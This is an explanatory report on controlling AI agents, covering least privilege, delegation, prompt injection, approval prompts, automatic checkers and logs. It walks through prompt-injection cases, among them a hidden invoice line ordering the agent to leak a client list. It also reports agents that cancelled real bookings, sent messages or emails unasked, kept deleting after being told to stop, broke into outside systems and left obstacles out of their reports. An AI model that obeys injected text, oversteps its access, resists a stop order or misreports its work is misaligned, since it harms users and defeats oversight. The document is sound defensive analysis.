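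One part remains at root level: the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. The October 2025 version already contained this rule. AISI does not know how far the agents in its test believed they were in a fictional scenario, but under OpenAI's rule that belief would not have excused GPT-5.6 Sol.

When instructions conflict, OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's and then the user's. Text in web pages and documents has no authority by default. A user's later instruction normally overrides an earlier one, so a careless message on Wednesday could loosen a mandate written on Monday. OpenAI's current rules partly guard against this. If a user has asked the model to prevent impulsive orders of sweets and later asks for a lava cake, the model should ask the user to confirm the exception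 before ordering it. thezvi would let users bind themselves more firmly.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. It sets a similar order of priority, with the Code first, then the operator's policies, then the user's instructions. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that staying within authorized scope is one of the Code's Human Control Requirements, which operators and users cannot override. The draft also bars models from expanding their own goals. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task it cannot complete without breaking a rule in the Code. OpenAI puts more emphasis on asking the user for a wider scope, which suits a task involving a phone bill better because the customer may be happy to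 allow the extra step.

Anthropic relies less on specific rules than OpenAI does. The constitution it uses to train Claude emphasises character and virtue, whereas thezvi describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of rules of action. Good character could help in a situation that no rule covers. But a model's judgement is harder for a principal to predict than a rule, so the mandate should state any limit that matters.

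That is sensible with any developer's model, because the published rules describe intended behaviour. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. Microsoft has not trained any models on its draft, and a revised version will guide development only from 2027, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, notes significant gaps between what developers promise and how their models behave.

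### Situations the mandate does not cover

An obvious objection is that nobody can foresee everything. The phone-bill mandate has seven parts but no instructions for what to do if the provider insists on a phone call, or if the extra $23 turns out to be for the sister's calls. A longer one would cover a few more cases, but its writer would still be guessing about a system they have never seen from the inside.

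Since the writer of a mandate cannot predict every situation, the usual solution is to add a default such as "If these instructions do not cover something, stop and ask me." The less the rest of the mandate covers, the more often the agent will interrupt. Suppose an agent does ten tasks a week, each with 30 steps. If the mandate covers 95% of the steps, the agent will ask 15 questions a week, which will take 45 minutes to answer at three minutes each. At 99% coverage, it will ask 3 questions, which will take 9 minutes. These figures are invented, but they show why it is worth adding each answer to the mandate so that the agent need not ask again.

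Questions take the user's time and can delay the work. An agent that stops at midnight to ask one may wait until morning for an answer and miss a deadline. Frequent questions can also leave the user with very little protection. OpenAI warns that if the agent's scope is so narrow that users must confirm trivial actions, they could get used to confirming everything automatically.

A narrower default reduces the number of questions. The agent could ask about a step the mandate doesn't cover only when that step would spend money, affect another person, disclose private information or be hard to undo. Otherwise, it could choose the most easily reversed option and mention it in its report. It would then download the usage record without asking, but would ask before agreeing to stay with the provider for two years.

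Both defaults depend on the model recognising that it has reached the limit of its mandate. The gym agent cancelled a real reservation to test whether the server would allow it, and may never have recognised that this needed permission. If such a mistake would do too much harm, the principal needs an access control that blocks the action even if the agent doesn't ask first.

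## The principle of least privilege applied to an agent

The usual rule for deciding how much access to allow is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wrote that every program and every user should have only the privileges necessary to complete the job. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a privilege. Neither reason depends on the program being malicious, so the principle applies to a well-behaved agent too.

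The principle of least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software, because the access an agent needs depends on the plan it chooses. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. The assistant could process the records itself or send them to an outside service. Both plans produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another organisation, and permission to read them does not include permission to share them.

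### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse its privileges on someone else's behalf. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and the compiler wrote debugging output to any file the customer named. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to any file in its own directory so that it could record statistics there, but that directory also held the billing records. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

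The compiler had permission to write to that file, but the customer did not. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the customer and Tymshare and could not indicate which it was using. The gym's booking server was also a confused deputy, because it used its own authority over every reservation for a user who was entitled to cancel only his own.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use *capabilities*. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. The customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A customer without a ticket for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it. Hardy had an interest in recommending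 capabilities, because he worked for a company whose operating system was built on them.

### Prompt injection

An AI agent takes instructions in ordinary language, which makes it much easier to confuse than a compiler. The model reads its principal's request, the documents it opens and the results of its tool calls as one body of text. Prompt injection exploits this by placing an instruction where the agent will read it.

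Suppose Maya, an office manager, asks an agent to check a cleaning company's invoice against the contract and email her firm's bookkeeper the total owed. Someone has added an instruction to the invoice to send the firm's client list to an outside address. It is in white type on a white background, so Maya can't see it, but the agent still reads it. If the agent treats the instruction as part of the task, it will use Maya's access to the client list on behalf of a stranger who has no access to it.

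Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that agents are more exposed to manipulation than people are. Anyone who can influence what an agent reads can try to steer it. Manipulating a human colleague takes social engineering, which organisations already treat as an attack and train their staff to resist.

A well-intentioned agent may still leak the list if it believes Maya wants it to. Better training reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers sometimes succeeded against even the most resistant model.

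Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, conclude that safeguards in the prompt cannot reliably prevent prompt injection once an agent has powerful tools, and argue for building least privilege into the surrounding system. If Maya's agent cannot open the client list and can email only the bookkeeper, the model cannot leak the list even if it obeys the hidden line.

### Giving the agent its own identity

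The easiest way to connect an agent is to give it the user's login. The software company Red Hat calls this *impersonation*. The agent inherits everything the user can do, and the systems it contacts cannot distinguish its actions from the user's. Under *delegation*, the agent has its own identity, the user grants it limited permissions, and the records show who acted and for whom.

Maya's permissions would be too broad for her agent even if they are right for her. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that organisations can give trusted employees wide access partly because other things restrain them, such as professional judgement, supervision and the prospect of losing their jobs. An employee who is allowed to pay any invoice may still hold one back because it looks odd. An organisation can't assume that an agent will show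 the same restraint.

A separate identity also makes an agent easier to investigate and to shut down. Microsoft recommends that each agent have a dedicated identity, a named owner and a documented purpose. If three agents share an account, all their actions look the same in the logs, according to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly. Changing the shared password to cut off one agent would also cut off the other two.

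An agent can have its own identity without having any authority of its own. In Red Hat's demonstration system, the server refuses every agent request for a protected document unless a user has delegated the work. Ibrahim and Li also require agents to act only under a user's delegation.

### Working out what the agent may do

Red Hat's system gives an agent only the permissions that both the agent and its user have. In one of its examples, Bob may read finance and administration documents, while the agent he uses may handle finance and engineering documents. When the agent works for Bob, it can open only finance documents and public ones. Bob can open three of the five documents in the demonstration himself, but only two through the agent.

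Least privilege adds a third set, the permissions that the task needs:

effective permission = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

Here *U* is what the user holds, *A* is what the organisation allows the agent, *T* is what the task needs, and ∩ means that a permission has to be in all the sets. Maya's request to check the invoice might work out as follows:

| Permission | Maya holds it (*U*) | The firm allows the agent to use it (*A*) | The task needs it (*T*) | Effective permission |
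|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the cleaning company's September invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the cleaning contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Email the bookkeeper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read other suppliers' invoices | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read the client list | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pay invoices | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read the building's entry log | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Maya holds six of these permissions, the firm allows the agent five, and the task needs four, but only three are in all three sets. If the agent's permissions were not limited to what the task needs, it could also read other suppliers' invoices, and a hidden instruction could cause it to misuse them.

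The entry log would show how long the cleaners were in the building, so the agent needs it to check the hours on the invoice. The firm lets the agent read the log because the agent also works for the security manager. But if the agent read the log for Maya, she could learn things she isn't allowed to know, and the agent would be a confused deputy. It should instead tell her that it could not check the hours.

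The firm probably already has records of the first two sets, but someone has to work out the third for each new task, often from a request of one or two sentences. Zhou and Zhang describe several ways to automate this. A system called MiniScope selects permissions that cover the plan the agent proposes. Another, Conseca, derives its rules only from sources that its designers have marked as trusted, which should stop an invoice from influencing the agent's permissions. If a language model selects the permissions, it can make mistakes, and the checks that follow will then enforce the wrong permissions.

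### Short-lived credentials

To use its permissions, the agent needs a credential, such as a password, key or token, which proves to a system that its holder may act. A token can carry a list of permissions and an expiry time. OAuth, a widely used standard, uses such tokens to let people give one service limited access to their account on another without sharing a password. Maya's agent could have a token that lets it read the invoice and contract and email the bookkeeper, and that expires after 15 minutes.

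A 15-minute token is usable for only 1/2,880 as long as a 30-day one, and a thief who finds it in a log file the next day can't use it. But an agent can do a lot of damage in 15 minutes, and expiry offers little protection against a hijacked agent that can keep renewing its own token. Renewal should therefore depend on whether the task is still open. Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity stable but granting extra permissions only for as long as a particular task requires them. It warns that temporary access without an expiry time becomes permanent in practice.

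An agent is safer if it never receives a reusable credential. According to Zhou and Zhang, MiniScope uses an intermediary that holds the credential and handles the agent's requests. A hidden instruction then can't make the agent reveal the credential, but it could still make the agent send the intermediary a harmful request.

### A check on every tool call

Saltzer and Schroeder called for a check on every access to every object, a principle they named *complete mediation*. When Maya's agent proposes to send an email, a program outside the model should confirm which agent made the request and for whom, check that the token is still valid, and compare the tool and its inputs with the agent's permissions before sending or blocking the message. The inputs matter because a general permission to send email would also cover sending the client list to a stranger.

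Zhou and Zhang describe Progent, a system that works this way. It checks each proposed tool call against a set of conditions and requires approval before it widens the agent's permissions.

The service that receives the request should check it again. Microsoft warns against services that assume the orchestrator, the program that coordinates an agent's work, has already checked it. In the gym case, a member lost their place because one kind of request went unchecked.

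Checks on tool calls can miss actions that bypass the tools. An agent that can write and run its own code might send a file over the internet without using its email tool. Some of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey therefore work below the level of tool calls. One of them, ceLLMate, intercepts the requests that a web browser sends, but someone has to work out which requests read an invoice and which pay it.

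A *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running programs, needs to limit both the files an agent can reach and its network connections. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out anything it can read, and one with unrestricted file access may be able to change the settings that keep it off the network.

Who can impose these limits depends on where the agent runs. A company that provides an agent as an online service can build the sandbox. Someone who installs an open-source agent on a laptop has to set one up, or the agent may run with all of the user's permissions on that machine.

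### Passing work to another agent

Agents can delegate too. Maya's agent might ask a second agent to compare the hourly rates in the invoice and contract. The second agent would need to read both documents but not to email anyone. *Attenuation* is the rule that permissions can shrink at each handover but never grow.

The O'Reilly article, whose author is developing a protocol for this purpose, describes a hypothetical bank where a planning agent may read forecasts of the bank's available cash. The planning agent asks one agent to draw charts and another to review the wording of a report. The chart agent doesn't need access to data on individual accounts, but it may receive it anyway because the planning agent passes on all the access it has. The article calls access that an agent has in practice, although nobody granted it, a "ghost permission". It proposes that each agent pass on strictly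 fewer permissions than it holds. This rule is stricter than necessary when an agent hands over its entire task, but most subtasks need fewer permissions.

Access controls can enforce attenuation without relying on a model to follow OpenAI's rule against using delegation to get around restrictions. Red Hat's system uses a token that records every handover, and allows only what every person and agent in the chain may do. In its example, Alice may read engineering and finance documents. She delegates to a summarizing agent with the same two permissions, and that agent passes work to a reviewing agent that may handle engineering and administration documents. When working for Alice, the reviewing agent can use only the engineering documents, because Alice doesn't have access to administration documents.

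Ibrahim and Li argue that OAuth is poorly suited to chains of delegation because a token's contents are fixed once it is issued, and each handover needs another token nested inside the last. They propose attaching conditions to a delegation and checking them whenever the agent makes a request. For example, an employee could let an agent read her mailbox only while the agent is operating inside the company's network.

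Attenuation does not control where information goes once an agent has legitimately received it. In another O'Reilly example, one agent gives revenue figures to a charting agent, which sends them to an outside service to draw the chart. Each agent acts within what it understands to be its scope, but the figures leave the company. To prevent this, the system also needs *information-flow control*, which tracks data and restricts who can receive it.

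### What access to a mailbox brings with it

A list of permissions can understate what an agent is able to do, because one permission may give access to others. Email is one example, since many services let users reset their passwords by email. In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity-security company Descope, warns that an agent with access to an inbox could reset the passwords of the user's bank and shopping accounts.

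Early users of Instinct, a personal assistant from Spear Street Technology, encountered a mild form of this problem in 2026. According to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise*, Instinct connects to a user's email, messages and calendar, and can access audio, location and screen data. The privacy company Captain Compliance reports that Anita Kirkovska noticed Instinct taking a sign-up code from her email to finish a restaurant booking on Resy.

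The user arguably wanted the agent to use the code, since it helped to complete the booking. But a service sends a code to check that the owner of the mailbox is taking part. If an agent can read the code, entering it no longer shows that a person is involved. General permission to read email also covers codes from a bank. If the agent can also send messages, an attacker could request a password reset and use prompt injection to make the agent forward the code.

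Permission to send email is separate from permission to read it, and an agent may not need to send. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists a case from 21 August 2026 in which Instinct sent an email from Katie Jacobs Stanton's account without asking. An agent with read-only access could not have sent the message. Stanton disconnected Instinct from her email, and Spear Street later said that it had made changes to prevent some actions. These reports come from individual users, so they do not show how often Instinct did such things.

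In September, Instinct began offering the agent its own email address, according to Cadena 3's *Instinct, el asistente de IA viral, ahora cuenta con su propio correo*. A user who wants to return a purchase can forward the order confirmation to that address, and the agent can deal with customer support. This is much closer to least privilege, because the agent gets the one message it needs and the bank's codes still go to the user. The benefit disappears if the user leaves the main inbox connected. The new address also lets the agent sign up for services itself, which creates more accounts to keep track of, and gives attackers another place to send hidden instructions.

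Microsoft describes the same problem in companies. An agent's access to email, files, support tickets and program code may look low-risk when someone reviews each connection separately, but an agent with all of them can use information and take actions in combinations that nobody approved. The person granting access should consider what the permissions allow together, including any passwords or codes the agent could find.

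### Withdrawing access

A principal may need to revoke an agent's access before it expires. Microsoft advises organisations to practise disabling an agent and to confirm that this invalidates its credentials. Zhou and Zhang point out that agents to which the first agent has delegated work may carry on after it has changed its plan, so they need attention too.

Another problem is that an agent's permissions can change while an approved action is waiting in a queue. In Shajari's example, a trading agent has permission to place an order, but new evidence leads the system to tighten the agent's trading limits before the order goes out. Shajari's system numbers each version of the agent's authority, so it can reject an order approved under version 41 if version 42 is now in force. In tests with a simulated broker, it blocked outdated orders before they reached the broker. Shajari does not claim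 that it would prevent harm in other fields.

Revoking an agent's access also doesn't delete information it has already copied. Captain Compliance reports that Claire Vo disconnected Instinct from her Google account and found it still summarizing her inbox. When she asked why, it replied that it had stored her emails in plain text for later searches. An agent's explanation of how it works is weak evidence, but the continued summaries suggest that it still had copies. Google could block new access to the account but couldn't delete copies stored elsewhere, so someone who withdraws an agent's access also needs to ask its provider to delete what it has kept.

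### Judging whether the controls work

A test of an enforcement system should measure both how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. A system that refused every tool call would stop every attack, but the agent would be useless. Suppose one system blocks all attacks in a test but lets the agent finish only half its tasks, while another lets 2% of attacks through and lets the agent finish 85% of its tasks. The second system might be a better choice if the agent only checks invoices, but the first might be better if it pays them.

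Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluations should also look for unauthorized effects that were possible but did not occur in the test. If no attack in a test asked for the client list, the results would look equally good whether or not the agent could open it. Inspecting the agent's permissions would show whether it could.

MiniScope can only be as precise as the permissions that services offer. If an email provider has a single permission for reading all messages, MiniScope can't limit an agent to just one message. Progent depends on conditions that correctly reflect what each tool does. A tool named "update contact" might also send that contact a notification, which a condition based on the tool's name would miss.

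Much of the evidence concerns whether controls enforce their own rules. Ibrahim and Li offer formal proofs for their system and measure how much time it adds to permission checks on large artificial datasets. Red Hat's demonstration shows that the overlap of two sets of permissions produces the expected access to five documents. These results matter, but they are weak evidence of how much useful work an agent could do under tight permissions.

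### Misuse of permitted tools and changing needs

Least privilege reduces what a hijacked agent can do, but some harmful actions remain possible. The hidden line in the invoice might say that the cleaning company has changed banks and give a new account number. Maya's agent could pass this on to the bookkeeper without exceeding its permissions, and the firm might then pay a thief.

Tighter conditions on the tool's inputs would help. Zhou and Zhang describe ToolFence, a system that checks where sensitive values come from. The firm could use such a check to require that any account number come from the signed contract. It could also limit the agent's messages to the bookkeeper to a figure in a fixed format, with no free text. A hidden instruction might still make the agent report the wrong total, but that would probably do less harm than a false account number or a leaked client list.

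An agent's needs can also change during the task. The invoice might refer to a letter in which the cleaning company raised its prices from September, and the agent would need to read that letter to check the total. The original permissions didn't include the letter because nobody knew that it mattered. The agent could stop and report that it can't finish, or it could ask for access to that one document, which takes someone's time. Whoever decides on the request should know that it came from the invoice, because an attacker could also use an invoice to make the agent ask for the client list. As Zhou and Zhang explain, a document can supply information for a decision without having the authority to approve it.

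Teams that expand an agent's permissions during a task may never reduce them. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent read-only access, later want it to fix the problems it finds, and then grant broader access than it needs. They rarely review that access afterward. An extra permission should therefore expire when the task that required it ends.

Very tight permissions can defeat their purpose by making the agent too frustrating to use. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection to be easy enough that people would apply it routinely. If Maya's agent stops whenever it needs another document, she may eventually give it her own login. It would probably be better to let the agent read all the firm's correspondence with the cleaning company from the start. That is more than it usually needs, but it includes the letter about prices and excludes the client list.

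## Approving, watching and stopping actions

Maya's firm can permit an agent to email the bookkeeper without knowing what each email will say. To judge a message before it is sent, the firm needs an *approval step*, where the agent must stop until a person agrees to the next action. Approval steps can catch mistakes that permissions allow, but each one interrupts somebody, and people tend to pay less attention as interruptions add up.

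### Which actions need approval

An approval step is most useful before an action that is hard to undo, expensive or visible to other people. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage a mistake would do, then applies rules in a fixed order. Deny rules come first and block the most dangerous actions unconditionally, so a broad allow rule can't override them. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and a person decides on the rest.

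Visibility deserves separate attention because a message that costs nothing can still commit its sender to something, and a correction doesn't erase the original. For someone selling a used keyboard from home, the rules might look like this:

| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading buyers' messages | Allow | It changes nothing |
| Confirming that the keyboard is still for sale | Allow | The listing already says so |
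| Accepting an offer | Ask | The buyer will rely on it |
| Giving a buyer the pickup address | Ask | The buyer can't unlearn it |
| Accepting less than the minimum price | Deny | The seller has already decided |

A shop could reasonably move the address to "allow", since its address is public anyway.

### The Meta Muse case

In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's personal AI agent, Muse, sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, which describes Robb's screenshots, says the buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb didn't know anyone was coming. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a bad rating. Muse apologized to the buyer in Robb's name and only then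 told Robb what had happened.

Robb at first said that he had not approved any of this. According to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, after going through the records with Meta he added that he had chosen "Allow Always" when Muse asked for permission to message buyers. The messages followed a template that included the pickup address, which he had entered himself. He had still expected Muse to check with him before it accepted an offer. Meta found no breach of its privacy controls but, according to Robb, promised to explain the permission more clearly. Reports disagree about the money. Mint mentions a $600 offer, while NDTV Profit says the screenshots show the keyboard listed at CA$15.

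The permission let Muse send messages, which it could use to accept an offer, reveal an address or falsely claim that someone was at home. By choosing "Allow Always", Robb also turned off later prompts that might have shown him how Muse was using the permission. Such a setting should therefore specify what the agent may do, such as "answer questions about the item", and require it to ask separately before doing anything else.

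Clearer wording would not have fixed every problem. The Los Angeles Times article *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Muse seemingly suggested Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set for another item. Meta acknowledged the error. An access control that enforced the minimum price could have blocked that message.

Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) says that every purchase now needs the user's approval. For other tasks, users can let Muse continue without asking and choose how long that permission lasts. An expiry date limits how long a misunderstanding can continue, but Robb's sale went wrong within a day.

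### What a request for approval should show

A request can look harmless because the reason to refuse it arose several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name doesn't show that the file contains more than the totals.

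Hossain and colleagues propose that a request show four things:

- the user's original restriction, word for word;
- the exact action, taken from the system's records instead of the agent's description;
- the combined effect of this action and the earlier ones, in a single statement;
- the evidence for that statement, including any gaps.

They tested this on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four designs.

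| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the original restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

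Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The advantage of the last design over the log could be due to chance. Even with that design, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also took twice as long as with a short description, and the extra time would be hard to justify for trivial actions.

Requests to run software commands are often even less informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Robb would have needed a request like "Accept this offer and tell the buyer your home address, so that he can come tonight?"

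*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a system from Amazon Web Services that can ask a person for a yes or no, or hand back control so that the person can change the details before the action goes ahead. For example, a seller using an agent could raise the price or suggest meeting at a café.

### How people respond to repeated requests

The largest published figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. The contrast suggests that people engage more with a plan than with one command after another. However, the 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless, and people may reject a plan because they want something different.

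An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence of *approval fatigue*, the tendency to stop reading approval requests after seeing many of them. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects.

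The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study did much better, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even when they saw only a short description. But their only task was to judge requests, half of which were unsafe. Anthropic's testers had other work to do and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to how people use an agent.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that asks a person to approve 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that asks for 5 approvals. After 300 harmless requests, the reviewer may be approving everything, including a dangerous one. The argument is based on a mathematical model rather than a study of people, though the decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it. Google DeepMind researchers, whose work the Singapore Consensus cites, expect attackers to deliberately cause approval fatigue.

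Fewer approval prompts do not necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed each action individually and let through about 40% of the overreach. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but about 60% of the overreach went ahead.

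The standing rules had little effect because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later. They then approved most of the overreaching actions when the prompts appeared. Participants approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically. A "never" rule would have blocked these actions without relying on anyone's attention, but people seem reluctant to commit in advance.

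Other users turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 reports of agents misusing files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. Some of the users in those 80 reports said the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session.

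Experienced users may keep supervising an agent even when they let it act without approving each step. Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, as jc-aiwiki summarizes it, found that use of full automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among those with at least 750 sessions, while the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says that experienced users step in when something seems unusual. They may have learned what to look for, but people who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

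### Automatic checks in place of a person

A second model can review the agent's actions without getting tired. Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for most subscribers in August 2026, works this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that some actions skip the check, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes. For everything else, the checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. The agent therefore can't use explanations to get an action approved, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the checking model.

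The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully about whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on real actions from its own employees' sessions and on artificial attempts to leak data:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly stopped, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
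| Overreach missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 artificial attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the wrong stops but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. Because there were only 52 real cases of overreach, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up" as permission to overwrite a shared project's history. The Muse case also depended on how far an earlier permission extended.

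In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, designed the comparison. Clearly dangerous commands are also easier to recognise than actions that slightly exceed a vague request. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate test of 128 deliberately varied requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and wrongly stopped 19.8% of the others. Some of the misses were actions that never reached the check, but auto mode still missed 70.3% of the overreaching actions that did. These tests used an earlier version of auto mode. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode and Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

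In September 2026 Anthropic also tested its checks on three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during security exercises. The auto mode checks would have blocked two. Three cases are too few to estimate how often the checks work, but they show that such checks can stop some serious overreach and miss some. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to important systems.

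Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when overreach is rare. Suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are out of bounds, and that a check catches 80% of those and wrongly stops 0.5% of the rest:

- Right stops: 0.80 × 10 = 8
- Missed overreach: 10 − 8 = 2
- Wrong stops: 0.005 × 9,990 ≈ 50

Of the 58 stops, 8 are correct, or about 14%. If 100 of the actions were out of bounds, the same check would make 80 correct stops and about 50 wrong ones. The share of correct stops therefore depends on how often the agent goes out of bounds, as well as on the check.

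At 20 seconds each, a person could review the 58 stops in about 19 minutes, while reviewing all 10,000 actions would take almost 56 hours. But someone who sees six false alarms for every real one may start dismissing every alarm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a related problem in the company's model training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms.

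Auto mode avoids most of these interruptions by returning each refusal to the agent with an instruction to find a safer way. After a mistaken refusal, the agent usually only needs to try again. But an agent that persists in a harmful action also gets more chances. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of being caught, at least one of three harmful attempts would get through about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Auto mode therefore halts the agent and calls in the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

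### Limits, delays and stopping an agent midway

Some safeguards, such as spending limits, don't require anyone to judge each action. A spending limit works best when the bank or payment service enforces it, and it needs to cover total spending as well as each purchase. With only a $50 limit per purchase, an agent could make twenty $45 purchases and spend $900. Adding a weekly limit of $100 would stop it after two purchases that week.

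An undo period gives people time to reverse an action before it takes full effect. For example, an email program could hold an agent's messages for ten minutes, or a storage service could keep deleted files for 30 days. This helps only if somebody finds out about the action in time. If Muse had notified Robb and waited an hour before sending his address, he could have cancelled the sale.

Watching an agent live can also help, though it is demanding. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents that operate a screen. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs when supervising, often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they also paid less attention to the rest of the page, and eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and often missing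 actions because the screen changed so fast. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users often cannot keep up with such supervision, partly because they are trying to do their own work at the same time.

The person watching an agent needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on its cooperation. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A dependable stop button ends the program that carries out the agent's tool calls or cuts off the agent's access to the account. In its own security tests, Anthropic now uses an automatic version that blocks an attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

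Stopping an agent midway can also cause problems. An agent stopped after cancelling an old insurance policy but before buying a new one would leave its user uninsured. The mandate should order the steps so that stopping is safe, for example by having the agent buy the new policy first. The agent also needs a working way to abandon a task. In a fourth incident that Anthropic disclosed in September, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

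### Logs and the agent's own account

A log should record every tool call with its inputs, its result and the permission that allowed it. The program that carries out the calls should write the log, and the agent should not be able to edit it. Meta says Muse keeps a full record of its actions, plans and the permissions its user has approved. Muse had told Robb about the missed pickup and the false reply, but only the review of the records with Meta revealed the role of "Allow Always".

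An agent's own account is weaker evidence because the model that chose the actions also writes the description, and nothing forces the two to match. A model can leave out obstacles, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, or give unreliable explanations for its actions. In July 2026 Anthropic said that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. Similarly, one of its monitors missed an incident because it accepted the models' reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

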